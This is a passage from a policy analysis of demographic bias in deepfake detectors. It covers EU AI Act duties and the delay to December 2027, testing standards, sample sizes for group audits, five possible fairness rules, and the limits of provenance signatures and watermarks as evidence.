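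But the Act sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups and doesn't specify which definition of equal treatment applies. The vendor of the detector in the example might disclose false positive rates of 2% and 8%, explain why it could not reduce the difference, and claim to have complied. A regulator could disagree, but would have to decide what "appropriate" means with little guidance from the Act. The technical standards meant to spell out these duties in more detail are mostly unfinished.

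Vendors of police detectors can also carry out the required compliance assessment themselves. The Act involves outside assessors for some biometric systems, but not for systems listed under law enforcement. Public police forces must separately assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it may harm, before they first use it. In practice, this resembles the British equality duty.

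Someone whose video a detector has flagged may still never see its accuracy figures. Vendors give their instructions to users, and police systems are registered in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot view. A complainant has no general right under the Act to inspect the vendor's tests. She would do well to approach an authority that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, because it can ask market regulators for documents.

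### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare error rates by ethnicity, a vendor needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law places in a special category of especially sensitive data. Sex and age are personal data but fall outside this category. The original Act let vendors of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias under strict conditions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, including platforms with deepfake detectors.

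Vendors may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. One condition is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. A vendor measuring how often its detector flags genuine recordings as fake should easily meet this condition, because a test set of synthetic faces contains no genuine recordings.

Two other conditions are more awkward. The organisation must not let other parties access the data, which makes it harder for vendors to share labelled videos or for an outside laboratory to check a vendor's results. It must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. But a detector that is equally accurate for all groups today may not be with next year's fakes, so a vendor that deleted its ethnic labels after one correction might have to recruit new volunteers for the next test.

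A testing laboratory could also rely on explicit consent, by recruiting people who agree to report their ethnicity, as BabelFake's participants did. It would then need Article 4a less, although participants can withdraw their consent.

For systems outside the high-risk list, Article 4a gives only a permission, and its final sentence states that this "does not create any obligation" to look for or correct bias. A platform can therefore decide not to test by ethnicity, but it can no longer plausibly claim that EU privacy law makes such testing impossible.

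### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days before that, European Union legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 through the Omnibus, citing delays in establishing technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how AI companies manage quality.

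The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European digital rights network, argues that the Commission should have supported the original rules with guidance, resources and enforcement instead of reopening them. Romero-Moreno describes a governance vacuum between December 2026, when the AI bans start, and December 2027, when the high-risk duties start. The legislators' concern about vague duties was reasonable, but measuring false positives by skin tone doesn't require a finished standard. The delay lets police rely on untested detectors for another 16 months unless national law stops them.

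Some detectors will have longer to comply. A vendor that puts a model on the market before the new date can keep selling units of that model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. Vendors regularly have to update detectors to catch fakes from new generators, so regulators will need to decide when retraining counts as a significant change. If retraining never counts, police in 2029 could be using an exempt detector with very different error rates from the version sold in 2027. If every small update counts, vendors will have a reason to postpone updates that would catch more fakes.

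### Labels, and why platforms fall outside

The AI Act's transparency duties started in August 2026. The Commission had published guidelines on them two weeks earlier, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026). Under Article 50, companies that supply AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and people or organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must generally disclose this. The disclosure duty is lighter for satire and art, and does not cover purely personal use. Companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

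A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply with Article 50, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they do. A draft from December 2025 proposed that makers of generators offer a free tool for recognising their generators' output, much as California's law requires. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can set common rules instead.

None of this requires a deepfake detector to work equally well for everyone. Article 50 covers unlabelled deepfakes, so a platform that wrongly labels a woman's genuine video "AI-generated" does not breach the article, even if it makes this mistake four times as often with dark-skinned women.

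Content moderation is not on the high-risk list either, so platforms have no duty under the AI Act to examine their detectors for bias. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks of discrimination, but does not specifically require them to measure error rates by group. Ordinary equality law may apply too. Britain's Equality Act covers private companies that provide services to the public, and an EU directive bans indirect ethnic discrimination in access to such services. A user could argue that the service includes being able to post a genuine video without having it falsely labelled as a deepfake.

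She would first need facts from which a court could infer a disadvantage. The British duty to make enquiries binds public authorities and others exercising public functions, so an ordinary platform can choose not to measure its error rates and then object that she has no figures. Researchers could collect figures themselves by asking volunteers from different groups to post genuine videos and recording which ones the platform labels. They should try to match the groups for lighting, camera and subject. A large difference in the rate of false labels would give her evidence to put before a court.

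## Testing standards and what a fairness rule could say

When a law requires "appropriate" accuracy, technical standards usually settle how to measure it, but none of the main standards requires the maker of a deepfake detector to report error rates by demographic group. Those that cover deepfakes have little or nothing on demographic groups, although some standards for other technologies do include rules on them.

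### Standards from neighbouring technologies

The most useful model is the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). It applies to systems that recognise people, for example by comparing faces, and excludes other uses such as estimating someone's age or emotions. A deepfake detector doesn't recognise anyone, so the standard doesn't cover it, but most of the method would work for it.

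Under the standard, testers should not infer people's groups from the recordings they are testing, because a flaw such as lens distortion could affect both the guess and the system's result. AI-Face does not meet this requirement. To compare the sexes, testers must ask people their sex or analyse their DNA. They must also write down in advance how large a gap they want to be able to find, how many samples they need, and what risk they accept of reporting a gap that doesn't exist or missing one that does.

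The standard lets testers express a gap as a difference or a ratio, but leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. ISO has marked the 2024 edition for revision, which would be a good opportunity to extend it to detectors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has shown that commercial products can be tested for differences in accuracy between groups. In its face recognition tests, companies submit their software and NIST runs it on images they have never seen. In 2019 it published results by sex, age and race or country of birth for 189 algorithms. Many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 or even 100 times as often in some groups as in others.

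The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested liveness checks, which confirm that a live person is in front of a camera. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports one vendor's claim that its product caught every attempted deception in every gender, race and skin tone group. It also reports that the products tested still needed to reject fewer genuine users. A vendor that advertises only its detection rates by group leaves out these wrongful rejections.

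### Tests and guidance for deepfakes

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) surveys techniques for labelling and detecting AI-made material but does not test them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American digital rights group, approved of the draft's caution and quoted its statement that "none of these techniques can be considered as comprehensive solutions".

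NIST is also developing a programme to help forensic examiners test detectors themselves. NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* describes tests that would use realistic material, such as low-quality surveillance footage, with fakes from both older and newer generators. Examiners would repeat the tests after each software update. These sensible requirements address failures that laboratory benchmarks often miss. But the plans measure performance by AUC and don't mention demographic groups. A judge can't work out from an AUC how often a tool flags genuine videos of dark-skinned men at the examiner's threshold.

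In a separate NIST project, described in *GenAI*, researchers generate realistic faces of people who don't exist, then swap and alter them to make difficult fakes. This protects real people's privacy. There is good reason to make the tests hard, since NIST cites a 45% to 50% drop in detectors' performance between academic tests and real use. However, a test without genuine pictures of real people can't measure how often a detector wrongly labels such pictures as fake.

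Forensic laboratories follow more general rules. ISO/IEC 17025:2017, which applies to all testing laboratories, requires them to validate their methods for the intended use. The Forensic Science Regulator's code for England and Wales, which has had statutory force since October 2023, also requires validation, and courts can consider a failure to follow it. Neither specifies a test of error rates by demographic group. The ISO 21043 series, which according to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026) covers forensic work from the scene to the courtroom, is similarly general. A laboratory could still decide that validating a detector for casework means testing it on the kinds of people who appear in its cases.

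The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body, gives examiners more specific advice. Its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, 2025) covers AI-generated images but relies on a trained person rather than a detector. The examiner checks the file's structure and metadata, then the scene itself, including lighting, shadows and human details. SWGDE accepts that examining the scene is subjective and warns that a skilled forger can alter a single image undetectably, so it recommends examining a series of images or a video.

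The details SWGDE lists include pores, blemishes and other skin textures. Ezeakunne and colleagues blamed skin texture for some of the detector false positives they found among dark-skinned people, and an examiner who has mostly studied light skin could make similar mistakes. Replacing a detector with an expert therefore doesn't remove the need to measure errors by group.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has a 2021 manual on image authentication. Krätzer's (2025) dissertation builds on ENFSI manuals and adds more detailed procedures for media forensics, which suggests that laboratories need more guidance than the manuals provide.

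In February the British government announced a framework for testing deepfake detectors against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation (UK government, *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*). Officials would then use the framework to set expectations for industry. *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, which the government published two weeks later, said the results would set new standards once complete. Neither announcement mentions results by group, although the public sector equality duty gives the government a good reason to ask for them.

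The TRIED proposal from WITNESS (2025) comes closest to covering both subjects. It gives criteria for judging how useful detectors are in real situations, including whether they treat people fairly and explain their results clearly. But it doesn't set a false positive rate that vendors must meet.

| Standard or project | Edition or status | Covers deepfake detectors? | Results by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
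| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | First edition, October 2024; due for revision | No | Yes |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Group results published in 2019 | No | Yes |
| NIST AI 100-4 | Final version, November 2024 | Yes, as an overview | Sets no requirements |
| NIST's forensic programme | In development, August 2026 | Yes | Not in the published plans |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | 2017 edition | Only through general rules on validation | No specific test |
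| Forensic Science Regulator's code | Statutory since October 2023 | Only through general rules on validation | No specific test |
| SWGDE's image guidance | Version 2.0, March 2025 | Covers AI images, but relies on examiners | Not part of its method |
| ENFSI's image manual | 2021 | Relies mainly on examiners | No specific test |
| UK government's framework | Results pending in February 2026 | Yes | Not mentioned |
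| WITNESS's TRIED | April 2025 | Yes | Fairness is a criterion, with no pass mark |

### How many recordings a group test needs

Suppose an auditor expects a detector's false positive rate for one group to be about 2% and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point. With *n* independent genuine recordings, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √[*F*(1 − *F*) / *n*].

Setting the margin to 0.01 and *F* to 0.02 gives

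*n* = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 750.

Comparing two groups takes more recordings, because chance affects both estimates. Suppose the true rates are 2% and 4%. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when the rates are equal, and a 20% risk of missing the real one. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

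A one-in-five chance of missing a twofold gap is fairly lenient. Halving that risk raises the requirement to about 1,520 recordings per group.

Ten clips of one person don't count as ten independent recordings, because a detector that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag the others. If the correlation between errors on clips of the same person is 0.3, an auditor using ten clips per person needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many recordings. That is about 4,200 clips of 420 people in each group, while BabelFake has 496 people in total.

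Testing intersectional groups requires many more recordings. Two sexes, three ranges of skin tone and four age bands make 24 groups, which would need about 27,000 independent genuine recordings at 1,140 each. They also make 276 pairs. If a detector treated all 24 groups identically, an auditor who tested every pair with a 5% risk of wrongly finding a difference would expect about 14 such errors. A standard correction keeps the overall risk at 5% by dividing it equally among the pairs, but it raises the requirement to about 3,050 recordings per group, or 73,000 in total.

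When a new generator appears, an auditor needs new fakes to measure the detection rate, but can reuse the same genuine recordings to measure false positives after the vendor updates the detector. Estimating a detection rate of about 90% to within three percentage points takes roughly 385 fakes per group, or 9,200 per generator for 24 groups. Testing ten generators would take 92,000. Software can produce these easily once enough people have agreed to have deepfakes made of them, but somebody still has to obtain each new generator and check that its output is realistic.

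The auditor can reuse recordings only if vendors never get them. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025), from Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, advises buyers not to judge commercial detectors by its public dataset, because the dataset's makers can't stop vendors from training on it. A public laboratory that kept its recordings secret, as NIST does for face recognition, could reuse them for much longer.

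### Five possible rules

A fairness rule could demand equal error rates across groups, limit the gap between them, set a minimum accuracy for every group, require vendors to publish their error rates, or prohibit decisions based on a detector alone. These rules prevent different harms, and some are much easier to enforce than others.

| Rule | Harm it prevents | How to game it | Main cost | Who could enforce it |
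|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | One group suffers more errors than another | Make results worse for the better-served group | Good detectors fail by chance | Nobody, because no test can prove exact equality |
| Maximum gap | One group suffers far more errors | Test too few people | More than 1,000 recordings per group | A regulator or large buyer |
| Per-group floor | A group gets a detector too poor to rely on | Test on easy recordings and old fakes | Some groups may have no approved detector | A regulator or large buyer |
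| Published error rates | Users trust every verdict equally | Merge groups or report only averages | Regular testing | Buyers, regulators and judges |
| No reliance on a detector alone | One false positive decides a case | Add a token human check | Time and expert fees | Courts and police; hard on large platforms |

A rule requiring strictly equal error rates would keep good detectors off the market, because almost every detector would fail it by chance alone. If a detector's true false positive rate is exactly 2% for two groups and an auditor tests 1,140 recordings from each, the detector will flag the same number in both only about 6% of the time. The detectors most certain to pass are useless ones that label every recording fake, as some of the competition entries discussed earlier did, or label none fake. A vendor could also move closer to equality by making its detector less accurate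 for the group it serves better.

A rule that limits the gap in error rates between groups can allow for chance differences in test results, provided it specifies who has to prove what. Suppose a regulator rejects a detector only when a test finds a statistically significant gap. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings from one group and 4% from another, a test of 100 genuine recordings per group would miss the gap nearly nine times in ten. A vendor could therefore improve its chances of passing by testing fewer recordings.

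The regulator can remove this incentive by making the vendor show that the gap is small. For example, the rule could require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in false positive rates to lie within two percentage points of zero. A detector with an actual false positive rate of 2% in both groups would need to be tested on about 1,030 recordings per group to have an 80% chance of passing. The rule should also limit both the gap in detection rates and the ratio of one group's false positive rate to the other's.

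Checking that a detector meets a minimum standard for each group takes fewer recordings than comparing groups. If the maximum false positive rate is 5% and the true rate is 2%, a vendor with about 270 independent genuine recordings from a group would have roughly an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its detector meets the limit. This matters for small groups, such as people whose speech has changed after a stroke, because finding 1,140 of them may be impossible. The rule protects people from a detector that is too inaccurate to use, and making the detector less accurate for other groups doesn't help a vendor to pass.

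A vendor could still pass by choosing an easy test. Clean studio recordings produce fewer false positives than compressed phone videos, and fakes from old generators are easier to catch. Detectors can do even worse on fakes designed to fool them. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent detectors on such fakes, and the best was only 82% accurate. The regulator should therefore choose the recordings and keep them secret. It would also have to decide what happens when no detector meets the floor for some group.

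Publishing error rates by group prevents less harm directly, but it lets a judge calculate how much weight a flag deserves and a police force compare two products before buying one. The main cost is testing, and no useful detector has to leave the market. Vendors could make their figures look better by merging groups, as in BabelFake's comparison of "white" and "non-white" people, or by publishing only overall accuracy. The rule should therefore specify the groups and require vendors to publish both error rates, the threshold, the number of people tested and the confidence intervals.

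This rule could be enforced more reliably through public tests than through vendors' own reports. DHS now has benchmarks for deepfake detection as well as identity checks, and *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports plans for recurring tests with named results. If DHS also broke these results down by group, as it did for mask checks, buyers would have figures that vendors hadn't selected.

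Prohibiting decisions based on a detector alone works even when nobody knows its error rates. It would stop a police officer from dropping a complaint because of one flag, and judges already know how to ask for supporting evidence. Scots criminal law has long had a similar principle. As Ali notes, prosecutors can't prove a crucial fact with one witness's testimony alone. The rule would do nothing for the victim of a deepfake that the detector missed, and it is hard to apply to a million uploads a day. It would also most disadvantage people who have no original device, no other witnesses and no money for an expert.

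The rule must also define supporting evidence carefully, because users will be tempted to count a second detector, and detectors can share the same mistakes. In a test of 400 images, Ali found that requiring two of five detection tools to agree, instead of accepting a flag from any one, cut false positives from 28% to 2%, while the detection rate fell only from 98% to 91.5%. But in his larger test of three detectors, at least two agreed on 33 false positives. The two detectors that made nearly all the errors would have agreed on only about 18 if their errors had been independent.

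Requiring two detectors to agree before a recording is flagged can also widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings of group A and 8% of those of group B, and the detectors make their mistakes independently. Both will flag 0.04% of group A's recordings and 0.64% of group B's. Far fewer genuine recordings are wrongly flagged in both groups, but group B's rate is now 16 times group A's instead of four times. If the detectors rely on the same misleading cue, such as skin texture, group B benefits less. Supporting evidence should therefore come from something other than the recording's appearance, such as a witness or the records on a phone.

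### Relying on provenance instead

Provenance records can reduce dependence on detectors. A camera or phone can attach a signed record of when it made a file, and editing software can add later changes to that record. Anyone can then check whether the file or its record has changed since the last signature, without analysing a face or a voice.

Provenance has its own limits as evidence. SWGDE distinguishes the integrity of a file from the truth of the scene it shows. A digital fingerprint can prove that a copy matches the original file, but not that the original shows a real event, because someone could have staged the scene.

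A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a recording is genuine. After watermarks first appeared in Ali's sample from X on 25 April 2026, OpenAI's checker still found none in 19 of the next 55 AI-generated images. Some of those 19 may have been older images posted late. Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence that an image is AI-generated, although Ali's zero false positives in 200 pictures are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.8%.

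Tamim and Khan's July 2026 study, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, raises further doubts about watermarks in court. They tested three methods that hide a statistical pattern in the words of AI-generated text. The detectors missed 70% to 83% of the watermarked texts even when no one had changed them. Paraphrasing the detected texts with a small language model removed the watermark in every run for two methods and in 58 of 59 runs for the third. The third detector also flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human-written texts. Tamim and Khan conclude that none of the methods satisfies more than two of the five *Daubert* factors.

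The study is much weaker evidence about deepfakes than its title suggests, because it didn't test watermarks in images, sound or video. It used only 30 watermarked texts per method, and all 41 successful removals for one method started from five texts. It also tested an open-source version of SynthID rather than Google's own system. Still, a court should ask the same questions about a watermark in a video: how often the checker misses it, how often it reports one that isn't there, and whether ordinary editing removes it.

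A fairness score that combined many criteria could hide a very high false positive rate for one group. Tamim and Khan ran into a similar problem when they scored each method out of 60 across 12 criteria. One method missed 83% of watermarked texts but still scored 40, the minimum for "conditionally forensic ready". They acknowledge this as a limit of points-based scoring.

Access to provenance is also unequal. Older and cheaper phones are less likely to sign recordings, and many surveillance cameras don't sign them either. Some people also have good reasons to remove the signed record. For example, details of when and where someone filmed police violence could expose that person to retaliation. The World Privacy Forum's *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance* warns that trade-offs in dealing with synthetic content could harm the lives and privacy of vulnerable groups.

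Unequal access to provenance signatures can produce unequal results even when a detector is equally accurate for every group. Suppose 80% of genuine recordings of people in group A have a valid signature, but only 40% of those in group B do. A platform accepts the signed recordings and runs a detector on the rest, with a false positive rate of 2% for both groups. Out of 1,000 genuine recordings from each group, it will wrongly flag four from group A and 12 from group B. Under a rule that required testing only the detector, the platform would find no gap. It would have to measure wrongful flags across the whole process, including the signature check, to find that genuine recordings from group B were three times as likely to be flagged.
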